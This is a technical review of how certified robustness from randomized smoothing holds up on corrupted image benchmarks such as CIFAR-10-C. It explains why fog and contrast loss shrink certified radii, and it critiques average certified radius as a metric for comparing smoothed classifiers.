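The C-bar sets are about as hard as the originals for an ordinary network, but for smoothed classifiers, CIFAR-10-C-bar is harder than CIFAR-10-C. The model from Sun and colleagues retains 68% of its radius on CIFAR-10-C-bar and 79% on CIFAR-10-C.

One likely reason is that the original set has three noise corruptions, and smoothed classifiers are trained on noisy images. But without those three, the retained fraction on CIFAR-10-C would still be 75%, so they account for less than half of the difference.

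The three most damaging corruptions on CIFAR-10-C-bar are inverse sparkles (48% of the certified radius retained), sparkles (54%) and brown noise (55%). The mildest is pinch and twirl, a geometric distortion, at 86%. None of the ten corruptions reduces the radius as much as fog or contrast.

On ImageNet-C-bar, plasma noise, a cloud-like pattern, reduces the average certified radius the most, to 0.065, or 11% of the clean score. Inverse sparkles are next, at 25%. Ordinary sparkles are the mildest corruption, at 67%, although they are among the worst on the CIFAR-10 version.

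An ordinary network's failure rate on a corruption poorly predicts the certified radius. The ordinary ImageNet network that Mintun and colleagues tested fails far more often on concentric sine waves than on Perlin noise, but the smoothed model retains similar shares of its certified radius under the two, 39% under the sine waves and 46% under Perlin noise.

### Do other certified models lose as much?

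Better training for certified robustness doesn't change the proportions much. Sun and colleagues also tested two methods designed to enlarge the certified radius on clean images. SmoothAdv trains the network on attacked images with added noise, and MACER adds a term to the training objective that rewards larger radii.

| Training method | Clean ACR | mACR on CIFAR-10-C | Retained | Retained under fog | Retained under contrast |
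|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 79% | 41% | 30% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.411 | 79% | 43% | 34% |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.426 | 79% | 43% | 34% |

Both methods raise the certified radius by similar percentages on clean and corrupted images, so either would still give a larger radius on foggy images. Training methods that target corruptions, such as FourierMix, can also raise the fraction of the clean radius that remains under corruption.

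All of these models use randomized smoothing, so the pattern might be specific to that technique. To check, Sun and colleagues tried CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to keep interval and related bounds on its outputs tight. On ResNet-110 the bounds were so loose that the ACR was about zero, and the method could not handle ImageNet, so they switched to the smaller ResNet-18 and compared robust accuracy at a single radius, 0.25.

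| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | All corruptions | High frequency | Middle | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Smoothing, Gaussian noise only | 65.0% | 52.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 42.8% |

The interval-bound model is much weaker overall but loses a similar share of its clean score. It retains 95% on high-frequency corruptions and 64% on low-frequency ones, compared with 95% and 66% for smoothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that their finding extends beyond smoothing, which is reasonable, though they tested only one alternative method on one small network. The results are for whole groups of corruptions, so they don't show whether fog and contrast are also the worst for the interval-bound model.

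### Drawings, photographs and hospitals

Test images can differ from training images in ways other than corruption. A classifier might be trained on photographs and then used on drawings, or trained on one hospital's scans and used at another. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) measures how certified radii change in such cases.

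One study tested smoothed classifiers on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The classifiers were trained on three of the four styles and certified on the fourth, with the usual number of noisy copies of each image. With ResNet-50, the average certified radius (ACR) was only about 6% lower on the unseen style than on the styles used in training.

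That is far less than the 21% loss on CIFAR-10-C, but the two experiments are hard to compare. The PACS models trained on three quite different styles, which probably taught them to ignore superficial differences, whereas the models from Sun and colleagues saw only clean photographs with added noise. This may explain why a switch from photographs to sketches did less harm than blur and fog. Alhamoud and colleagues also report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, and no single model necessarily achieves them all.

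Alhamoud and colleagues trained a model to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested it on images from a hospital it had not seen. Certified accuracy against pixel changes fell four times as much as on PACS, even though tissue slides from two hospitals look far more alike to a layperson than a photograph and a sketch do.

Alhamoud and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the PACS results in a shorter version of the study, presented at a 2023 workshop. They used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how different each style was from the other three, and found that it did not predict how well certified robustness carried over. Photographs were the furthest from the other styles, yet certified accuracy carried over to them best. In the longer version, the average radius for shifts in an object's position was higher on the unseen photographs than on the training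 styles. Pretraining might explain this. In their experiments on adversarial training, the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet's photographs, and if the certified models did too, they had already been trained on photographs.

The workshop paper also found that ViT-Base, a larger transformer, had better certified robustness than ResNet-50 on both familiar and unseen styles. Sun and colleagues tested no transformers, so it is unclear whether a stronger network would help as much with fog.

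### Newer measurements

Searches of preprints posted between June 2024 and October 2026 found no newer certification of CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. The 2022 results from Sun and colleagues therefore remain the most complete found, and those from Jeong and colleagues are the most detailed on severity. The searches may have missed work that appeared only in journals or company reports.

Several recent papers study related problems. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) describes two common ways a change of domain lowers the ACR. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a shift caused by the smoothing method itself, not by image corruption. Diffusion-denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy of an image with a denoising network before classifying it, and the cleaned copies differ slightly from real images. The paper presents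 a way to train the base classifier to handle that difference and reports results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* certifies predictions on CIFAR-10.1, whose images are new but not artificially corrupted. Standard Gaussian smoothing labeled 39% of them correctly with a certified radius above 0.3, and 24% correctly with a radius above 0.5.

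## Why do fog and loss of contrast shrink certified radii most?

Sun and colleagues attribute the damage from fog and reduced contrast to the Gaussian noise used in training, which they say makes a network robust to changes in fine detail but much less robust to changes across broad areas of the picture. Another, simpler cause is that both corruptions fade the image, so the same noise or attack is larger relative to what remains of it.

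### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, it ranges from zero, which is a flat colour, to at most 16 cycles, because the image is 32 pixels wide. Low frequencies carry broad differences, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies carry texture and sharp edges. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is.

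Photographs hold most of their power at low frequencies. Sun and colleagues write that the amplitude of the waves that make up an image falls roughly as the inverse square of their frequency. That relationship usually applies to power, which is the amplitude squared, and the estimate below assumes it applies to power here too. Gaussian noise adds the same power, on average, at every frequency.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values typically differ from the mean colour by 0.2, the lowest-frequency Fourier components of each colour channel have a magnitude of about 1.4, and those at 16 cycles per image have a magnitude of about 0.09. Smoothing noise at σ = 0.25 adds about 0.25 to each component. The noise is therefore stronger than the image in every component above about six cycles, which is roughly 90% of them. A network trained on such noisy images can learn little from fine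 detail and has to rely on broad shapes, so it performs well when a corruption alters the detail but badly when it alters the shapes.

### What noise training does to an ordinary network

This pattern also appears without any certificates. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images with one trained on Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. These are their accuracies, averaged over severities:

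| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 67.7% | 94.9% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 71.9% | 57.0% |

Nobody added smoothing noise to the test images here, so the training alone cost 18 percentage points on fog and 25 on contrast.

If reliance on broad shapes is the problem, pushing a network towards fine detail should help, but the evidence is mixed. Yin and colleagues filtered out the lowest frequencies of each image before passing it to the network. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter slightly lowered accuracy on both corruptions.

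### The three groups of corruptions

Sun and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version in CIFAR-10-C, averaged the strength of the difference at each frequency, and grouped the corruptions with similar spectra. The model trained with Gaussian noise alone has an ACR of 0.461 on clean images. Its ACR is 0.435 on the high-frequency group (noise, pixelation and compression), 0.353 on the middle group (blurs and elastic transformation) and 0.301 on the low-frequency group (brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow).

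"High" is relative to photographs. Pixelation and compression count as high-frequency because they alter fine detail, where photographs have very little power.

Some of the boundaries are debatable. Like Yin and colleagues, *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) treats many blurs as high-frequency corruptions, because blurring removes fine detail.

### Testing one frequency at a time

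Real corruptions mix many frequencies and differ in strength, so Sun and colleagues also tested one frequency at a time at a fixed strength, using a method adapted from Yin and colleagues. They scaled a single wave to an l2 size of 4 and added it to or subtracted it from each colour channel of a test image, choosing at random for each channel. Spread over all 3,072 values in the image, a change of that size shifts a typical value by about 18 on the 0-255 scale. For each wave, they certified 200 altered images and plotted the ACR as one point on a map.

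The ACR was below 0.3 at low-to-middle frequencies and stayed high at the highest frequencies. This held for training with Gaussian noise alone, SmoothAdv and MACER.

This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation. Every wave has the same size, so CIFAR-10-C's uneven severity settings cannot explain the result. Loss of contrast cannot explain it either, because adding a wave does not reduce the contrast of the original image (apart from any clipping).

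### CIFAR-10-F

Single waves are unlike anything a camera records. Sun and colleagues therefore built CIFAR-10-F, which adds noise centred on a chosen frequency but spread over its neighbours. Before scaling, the strength of the noise at frequency f is

P(f) / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α

where f_c is the central frequency and α sets how quickly the noise weakens away from it. P(f) follows the spectrum of the clean image, within limits, so the noise is stronger where the picture itself is stronger. A random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 varies the strength, and each wave's stripes start at a random position.

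With α = 3, the formula divides the noise's strength by 125 at four cycles from the central frequency, so the noise stays in a narrow band. With α = 0.5, about 45% of the strength remains at that distance. Sun and colleagues made 192 test sets by combining 16 central frequencies, four values of α and three overall sizes (8, 10 and 12). They left out frequency zero because it only changes the overall brightness.

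When the noise was concentrated, certified radii dipped at low-to-middle frequencies, as in the single-wave test. CIFAR-10-F also showed that the ranking of two models can depend on the frequency. One model was trained on Gaussian noise and the other on AugMix's blended images, both with an extra term that rewards consistent predictions, and their curves crossed in the middle of the range. The CIFAR-10-C results hint at the same thing, since the Gaussian model scores higher on the high-frequency group (0.520 against 0.496) and lower on the low-frequency group (0.346 against 0.357). Which model has the higher mACR therefore depends partly on how many corruptions of each kind the benchmark includes.

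Frequency biases can be hard to determine, though. Sun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment favours high frequencies when they discuss the single-wave test on CIFAR-100, but say it tends to favour low frequencies on CIFAR-10-F.

### Where frequency is a poor guide

Brightness is about as low-frequency as a corruption can be, yet the model keeps 95% of its clean ACR under it on CIFAR-10-C. Fog and contrast cause the low-frequency group's poor average. Without them, the group averages 0.393, well above the middle group's 0.353. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100-C (0.179 against 0.167) and ImageNet-C (0.246 against 0.228). On ImageNet-C, the reversal depends on brightness, because snow and frost both do more damage than any corruption in the middle group.

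At severity 2 on CIFAR-10-C, the code in yamle makes a grey pixel brighter by 0.1, and its contrast routine halves each pixel's difference from the mean colour. Both changes move the ordinary image above by about 5.5, and both are mostly low-frequency. But the model that Jeong and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise keeps 97% of its ACR after the brightening and only 39% after the loss of contrast. Unlike the loss of contrast, brightening leaves the differences between pixels intact, except where values reach the maximum.

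Contrast loss weakens every wave by the same proportion, apart from the flat average colour, so calling it a low-frequency corruption is a little misleading. The largest absolute changes are at low frequencies only because photographs have their strongest waves there.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little power, but needs the low ones.

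### How fading shrinks the radius

Sun and colleagues end their paper by calling for a better theoretical understanding of the gap between frequencies. The radius formula alone explains part of the loss under fog and contrast. The derivation below does not come from any of the papers discussed here and has not been peer reviewed.

Let μ be the mean colour of an image x, and let c be the share of contrast that remains. The faded image is μ + c(x − μ). Smoothing adds noise ε with standard deviation σ, and the result can be rearranged:

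μ + c(x − μ) + ε = μ + c[(x + ε/c) − μ]

The right-hand side is the original image with noise of standard deviation σ/c, faded afterwards. Suppose the base classifier ignores contrast, meaning that it gives the same answer before and after fading. Its top-class probability on the faded image at noise level σ then equals its top-class probability on the clean image at noise level σ/c. The radius formula still multiplies by σ, which is c times σ/c, so

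radius on the faded image at σ = c × radius on the clean image at σ/c

At half contrast, the noise counts double and so does any attack. Jeong and colleagues report clean ACRs of 0.424, 0.525 and 0.511 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Half contrast at σ = 0.25 should therefore give about 0.5 × 0.525, or 0.26. Straight-line estimates between the published scores fill in the other predictions:

| Severity | Contrast kept | Equivalent noise level | Predicted ACR | Measured ACR |
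|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.071 |

Severity 5 would require a clean score at a noise level of 1.67, which Jeong and colleagues do not report. At that level, the noise in the ordinary image above would be stronger than the picture even in the broadest waves.

Fading alone predicts about 63% of the loss at severity 2 and 76% at severity 4. At severity 1 it predicts nearly all of it, though the measured scores have a sampling error of around 0.03.

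The predictions describe a rather favourable case. The 0.525 comes from a network trained at σ = 0.5, but the network tested was trained at σ = 0.25 on full-contrast images. It had not been trained on images this faint under this much noise, and it probably does not ignore contrast either. Better training might recover some of the remaining loss. FourierMix, the training method Sun and colleagues propose, raises the share of the ACR kept under reduced contrast from 30% to 41%.

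Using less smoothing noise on faded images would not restore the radius. At half contrast and σ = 0.125, a network unaffected by contrast would match the 76.6% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, but its ACR would be about 0.21, half the clean value of 0.424.

### Are the smoothed models at fault?

Sun and colleagues tested leading CIFAR-10-C models that have no certificates, and accuracy stayed high in all three groups and at every severity. They conclude that the loss of certified radius points to a shortcoming in the certified methods, not to the difficulty of low-frequency corruptions.

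Yin and colleagues' results support the first half of this argument. Their AutoAugment network was 94.6% accurate on fog and 95.3% on reduced contrast, compared with 96.9% on clean images, even though they had removed brightness and contrast changes from its training. The corrupted images therefore still contain enough information to identify the subject.

But a network can classify faded images accurately and still have smaller radii on them. If a network ignores contrast perfectly and a change δ fools it on the clean image, then the smaller change cδ fools it on the faded image, for the same reason that noise counts for more there. At half contrast, a change half as large is enough. A network that ignores contrast should be accurate on faded images, but it can't avoid this loss of radius.

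The argument about fading applies to any guarantee measured in pixel distance. This may help explain why the interval-bound model, which was trained without smoothing, lost a similar share of its robust accuracy on low-frequency corruptions. The frequency explanation could apply to that model too, but less directly. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, like noise training, lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, so other kinds of robust training may produce the same bias.

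The criticism by Sun and colleagues applies to the part of the loss in certified radius that fading does not predict. At half contrast on CIFAR-10-C, this part is the drop from 0.26 to 0.166.

### Separating the two effects in fog

Fog fades the image and adds a cloud pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, fog at severity 4 and the contrast corruption at severity 2 both leave half of the original contrast. Jeong and colleagues measured ACRs of 0.125 for the fog and 0.166 for the contrast corruption. At 40% contrast, the ACRs are 0.078 and 0.113. The cloud pattern therefore seems to lower the ACR by only about 0.04, which is close to the sampling error. Fading seems to account for most of the drop, including any part that comes from the network being unused to faint images.

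At severities 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10-C, the frost corruption adds a photograph of ice crystals without fading the original image, yet the ACR still falls by 14% and 24%. These drops cannot come from fading, but they could come from sensitivity to broad added patterns.

On ImageNet-C, the added cloud seems to matter much more. Fog leaves 25% to 40% of the contrast and the contrast corruption leaves 5% to 40%, yet fog has the lower ACR, 0.013 against 0.027. Since 0.013 is an average over five severities, even the mildest fog cannot have an ACR above 0.065. Fading to 40% should give roughly 0.35, based on the clean ImageNet score of 0.875 that Jeong and colleagues report at σ = 1. This estimate combines models from two papers and assumes a similar score at a noise level of 1.25, but the gap is too large for fading alone to explain. Certifying images with the cloud pattern added at full contrast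 would measure its effect directly.

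## When does a higher average certified radius mean a more robust model?

One model is clearly more robust than another if it certifies at least as many images at every radius and more at some. It then has the higher average certified radius (ACR), because ACR is the area under the certified-accuracy curve. But a higher ACR doesn't show that a model is more robust in this sense, because the two curves can cross. The model with the higher ACR then certifies more images at some radii and fewer at others.

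Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao and two colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2025, that ACR has pushed research in the wrong direction and that researchers should stop using it for smoothed classifiers. (The Sun who led the 2022 measurements on corrupted images is Jiachen Sun, a different person.)

### A classifier that ignores the picture

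Imagine a classifier that answers "ship" whatever it is shown. All noisy copies of an image get the same class, so every image gets the largest radius that the procedure can return. If the test set has K equally common classes, the classifier is right on one image in K, and

ACR = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) / K

This grows without limit as the number of noisy copies n increases. Chenhao Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can therefore reach any ACR, given enough copies.

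The theorem matters little in practice for clean CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.25 with the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of 0.095. It would need more than 10⁷⁶ copies of each image to match the 0.461 that Jiachen Sun's group measured for a network trained with Gaussian noise.

On heavily corrupted images, the constant classifier can have a higher ACR than a trained model, even though it ignores the image. It scores 0.095 on every corruption at every severity, while the Gaussian-trained model that Jeong and colleagues tested scores 0.078 on the strongest fog and 0.046 on the strongest loss of contrast. The trained model still labels 31% of those foggy images and 18% of those low-contrast images correctly, compared with 10% for the constant classifier.

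The number of copies can also change which model has the higher average certified radius. Chenhao Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other classifies every image correctly with a top-class probability (p_A) of 0.9.

| Noisy copies (n) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
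| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has a higher average certified radius than the other classifier at 50 copies, a lower one at 100, and a higher one at 200 or more. At the standard 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.91 compared with 1.26, even though it is wrong on half the images.

### Why easy images dominate the average

The certified radius R rises with p_A at a rate of

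dR/dp_A = σ√(2π) · e^(R²/2σ²)

The radius grows with p_A at a rate of about 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and nearly 300σ at 0.999. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. The first change removes nine wrong votes in every thousand on an image that was already safe, while the second makes the base classifier right three times out of four on an image it had always misclassified.

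The image at 0.999 does withstand a larger attack, and ACR correctly averages the guaranteed distances. But ACR is a poor measure of how many images have any guarantee, which is a flaw for readers who want to know that.

### Did training methods sacrifice the hard images?

Chenhao Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 models from several training methods. These are some of their results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy at four radii:

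| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Their own method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Among these four methods, the share of correctly classified images goes down as ACR goes up. At the other two noise levels and on ImageNet, Gaussian training always has the lowest ACR, and none of the newer methods is more accurate, though CAT-RS, the method Jeong and colleagues proposed, matches its accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 1. But among the newer methods in these settings, a higher ACR doesn't always come with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, CAT-RS beats SmoothAdv on both ACR (0.562 against 0.544) and accuracy (76.3% against 73.4%).

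Their own method was designed to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images with a low p_A. They then trained the network more often on the images with large radii, and searched for noise that would make it misclassify images it nearly always got right. At σ = 1 they discarded 42% of the training images and still had the highest ACR of all the methods they compared on CIFAR-10.

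This is good evidence that ACR can go up while a model gets worse on difficult images. However, discarding those images on its own left accuracy almost unchanged at σ = 0.25 (81.2% against 81.3%) and σ = 0.5 (68.4% against 68.7%), while the adversarial noise on its own lowered accuracy by about five percentage points at both levels.

The gains at large radii are also real, as Chenhao Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Someone worried about attacks of size 1 should prefer a model that certifies 38.5% of images at that radius to one that certifies 23.7%. But a single ACR isn't enough to choose a model for every user, because someone who mainly needs the right answer on as many images as possible, with some protection against tiny attacks, should choose differently.

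### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Chenhao Sun and colleagues suggest reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set instead of ACR. For every p from 0.5 to 1, this distribution gives the share of images on which the base classifier picks the correct class with probability at least p. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every p.

ACR can be calculated from this distribution. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the formula as

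ACR = ∫ R(p) w(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to 1

where w(p) is the density of images at p. The density varies with the model and dataset and follows no standard curve, so it has to come from measurement.

At a fixed noise level and budget, the distribution of p_A holds the same information as the certified-accuracy curve with the horizontal axis relabelled, but it can also be used to calculate certified accuracy at other budgets. Chenhao Sun and colleagues use it to work out, without running the model again, how their σ = 1 model would do with only 100 noisy copies and a 1% error rate. Certifying a radius of 0.5 would then require a p_A of at least 0.81, and 31.6% of the images reach that. With 100,000 copies, the certified accuracy at the same radius is 36.5%.

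The drawback is that in many pairs of models, neither is clearly better. CAT-RS beats SmoothAdv at every p when σ = 0.25. But Gaussian training is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so none of the newer methods beats it at every p.

Searches up to October 2026 found no published reply to this critique. ACR and its equivalents remain in use. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) reports ACR, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes choosing the noise level with the largest area under the certified-accuracy curve. The regression paper also reports accuracy among the certified predictions alone, which separates how many predictions are certified from how accurate those predictions are.

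### More zeros on corrupted images

The Gaussian-trained model from Jeong and colleagues gets a radius of zero on 23% of clean CIFAR-10 images, because it misclassifies them or abstains. On CIFAR-10-C, this share is 36% overall, 48% for fog and 61% for reduced contrast.

If better training raised p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 on every image with a certified radius of zero, the ACR would stay the same, although the model would have come much closer to recognizing those images. A model can also have a higher ACR than one that is right four times as often. Suppose one model has a p_A of 0.99 on 20% of foggy images and fails on the rest, while another has a p_A of 0.65 on 80% of them. At σ = 0.25, the first has an ACR of 0.12 and the second 0.08.

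Something like this happens in the results that Jeong and colleagues report for CIFAR-10-C:

| Test images | Gaussian: ACR | Correct | SmoothAdv: ACR | Correct | MACER: ACR | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.424 | 76.6% | 0.544 | 73.4% | 0.531 | 79.5% |
| Fog | 0.197 | 52.4% | 0.279 | 45.4% | 0.266 | 53.8% |
| Contrast | 0.146 | 39.4% | 0.228 | 34.8% | 0.195 | 42.8% |
| All fifteen | 0.343 | 64.4% | 0.447 | 63.7% | 0.409 | 68.8% |

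On foggy images, SmoothAdv has an ACR 42% higher than Gaussian training, but its accuracy is seven percentage points lower. Averaged over all corruptions, SmoothAdv has a higher mACR than MACER (0.447 against 0.409) but lower accuracy (63.7% against 68.8%). Its mACR is higher because the images it classifies correctly have a larger average radius, about 0.70 against 0.59 for MACER (ACR divided by accuracy). On clean images, the certified-accuracy curves of the two methods cross at a radius of about 0.4.

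A method can have a higher ACR without being less accurate on corrupted images, though. CAT-RS has both the best mACR (0.475) and the best accuracy (70.1%) in the same study. Chenhao Sun and colleagues identify it as the method that puts the most weight on easy images in training, so this bias does not always lead to lower accuracy on corrupted images.

### Two papers with opposite rankings

Jiachen Sun and colleagues also tested SmoothAdv and MACER on CIFAR-10-C at σ = 0.25, and got the opposite order:

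| Paper | SmoothAdv: clean ACR | mACR | MACER: clean ACR | mACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | 0.544 | 0.447 | 0.531 | 0.409 |
| Jiachen Sun and colleagues | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.539 | 0.426 |

A difference in definitions can't explain this, because Jeong and colleagues modelled their evaluation on the preprint of the other study, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021), and both papers use 100,000 noisy copies per image. The corruptions can't fully explain it either, since the order is already reversed on clean images.

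The trained networks (checkpoints) are the most likely cause. Jeong and colleagues used publicly released models where they could, and chose SmoothAdv settings that its inventors had found to work best. When they trained models themselves, they ran 150 epochs (passes through the training data), while Jiachen Sun and colleagues ran 200. Such training details affect ACR a great deal. For plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, the clean ACR is 0.424 in one paper, 0.461 in the other and 0.486 in the critique by Chenhao Sun and colleagues, who trained on four noisy copies of each image. That spread of 0.062 is three times the largest gap in clean ACR between SmoothAdv and MACER in either paper. Random variation between training runs seems to matter much less. When Chenhao Sun and colleagues trained their own method three times from different random starts, the standard deviation of its ACR was 0.002.

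In the critique, SmoothAdv also scores higher than MACER on clean images, 0.544 to 0.529. Its SmoothAdv results match those of Jeong and colleagues to the last digit at every radius, so the two papers probably used the same network and their comparisons aren't independent.

Input normalization is another possible cause. Jeong and colleagues normalized the images, while Jiachen Sun and colleagues did not. This step may affect one training method more than another, which could be tested by training and certifying both methods with and without normalization. Preprocessing can have large effects. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), clipping the sound signal after adding noise lowered the share of spoken keywords with a correct, certified prediction from 92.25% to 80.05%.

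### How large is the sampling error?

The two papers also certified different numbers of images, 100 per corruption and severity in one and 500 in the other. At σ = 0.25, every radius lies between 0 and 0.95. Numbers confined to that range cannot have a standard deviation above half its width, or about 0.48, and they reach it only if half the images score zero and half score the maximum. The standard error of an average over m images, meaning its typical distance from the average over the full test set, is therefore at most

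0.48 / √m

The standard error of the average certified radius (ACR) is at most about 0.02 for 500 images and 0.05 for 100. The limit is tighter for low scores, because the standard deviation cannot exceed √(ACR × (0.95 − ACR)). With an ACR of 0.187 on fog, the standard error for 500 images is at most 0.017.

The error in mACR would be at most 0.0025 if the 37,500 images that Jiachen Sun and colleagues certified for each model were unrelated. But if the same 500 photographs appear under every corruption, a photograph that is hard to recognize in fog will often be hard to recognize when blurred. In the worst case, the extra versions add no information about which photographs are typical, and the error stays at 0.02. For the 7,500 images of Jeong and colleagues, the corresponding limits are 0.006 and 0.05.

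Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the reversed ranking. A sample of unusually easy photographs should raise the scores of both methods, but Jeong and colleagues measured an mACR that was 0.036 higher for SmoothAdv and 0.017 lower for MACER than Jiachen Sun and colleagues did.

### Comparing models on the same photographs

Two models can be compared much more precisely if both are certified on the same images. The evaluator subtracts one model's radius from the other's on each image and averages the differences. If the radii have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of ρ across images, the standard error of the average difference is

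√((s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_A s_B) / m)

The correlation is usually positive, since most models find the same photographs easy, and the last term then removes much of the error.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.35. With 100 different images for each model, the error of the difference is 0.049, so the gap of 0.038 that Jeong and colleagues found between SmoothAdv and MACER could easily be chance. With the same 100 images and a correlation of 0.9, the error is 0.016 and the gap is more than twice as large. The gap of 0.015 in the other paper is also about twice its error if 500 images are shared. Both rankings may then be right for the particular networks tested, which again suggests that the networks differ. (The correlation of 0.9 is a guess, and evaluators who publish the radius of each image would let others replace it with a measured value.)

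Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) tested methods for finding flaws in 24 tissue slides. The uncertainty was about ±0.19 on a single method's score but ±0.015 on the difference between two closely related models.

Pairing also helps when comparing corruptions. An evaluator can average the differences in radius between the foggy and blurred versions of the same photographs to see which corruption lowers a model's radius more. The result still applies only to the benchmark's severity settings.

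### What the mean over corruptions hides

mACR gives each of the fifteen corruptions equal weight, however badly the model does on any of them. The Gaussian-trained model from Jiachen Sun and colleagues has an ACR of 0.187 on fog and an mACR of 0.363. Doubling the fog score would raise the mACR by only about 3%, to 0.375. Adding 0.013 to each of the other fourteen scores would produce the same increase without improving the model's certified robustness on fog.

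On ImageNet-C the fog score is 0.013, and even a tenfold improvement would raise the mACR by only 3%. This affects how models rank in practice. Jiachen Sun and colleagues trained two ImageNet models with different image augmentations. The model with the slightly lower mACR (0.391 against 0.395) has three times the ACR on fog (0.041 against 0.013) and a 64% higher ACR on reduced contrast.

The choice of corruptions also gives some conditions more weight than others. Three of the fifteen are kinds of noise, so noise counts three times as much as fog. If we know roughly how often each condition occurs where a system will be used, an average weighted by those frequencies makes more sense than mACR. If fog is rare but a mistake in fog would be disastrous, the fog score should be considered separately.

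### Absolute radius or retained fraction?

The retained fraction, a model's ACR on corrupted images divided by its clean ACR, is useful for comparing corruptions or testing whether a training method specifically protects against corruption. It is a bad way to choose a model, because weak performance on clean images can raise the score, and even a constant classifier retains 100%.

Results from Jiachen Sun and colleagues include a less extreme case. A model trained with AutoAugment has a clean ACR of 0.411 and an mACR of 0.372, so it retains 91% of its clean ACR. A model trained with Gaussian noise and an extra term that rewards consistent predictions has scores of 0.535 and 0.439, so it retains 82%. But the second model has the higher ACR on all fifteen corruptions.

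The 91% is also suspicious. The AutoAugment model scores 0.451 on images corrupted with Gaussian noise, well above its score on clean images, and five other corruptions also appear to raise its score. Corruption shouldn't help that much. The clean score may come from a different sample of photographs or contain a mistake, and any error in it changes the retained fraction for every corruption.

### Scores at different noise levels

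ACRs measured at different noise levels (σ) are hard to compare because the largest possible radius is proportional to σ. Doubling σ doubles the score of a constant classifier, while a real model loses accuracy as the noise grows. These are the results of Jeong and colleagues for Gaussian training on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| σ | ACR | ACR / σ | Correct | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
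| 0.25 | 0.424 | 1.70 | 76.6% | 42.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.51 | 47.1% | 33.8% | 13.3% |

The model at σ = 0.5 has the highest ACR, the one at 0.25 is the most accurate, and the one at 1 is the best against large attacks. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* divides ACR by σ, which makes sense there because the scale of its inputs varies. Dividing by σ would be misleading for images, because an attack of size 0.5 changes the picture by the same amount whatever σ the defender picks.

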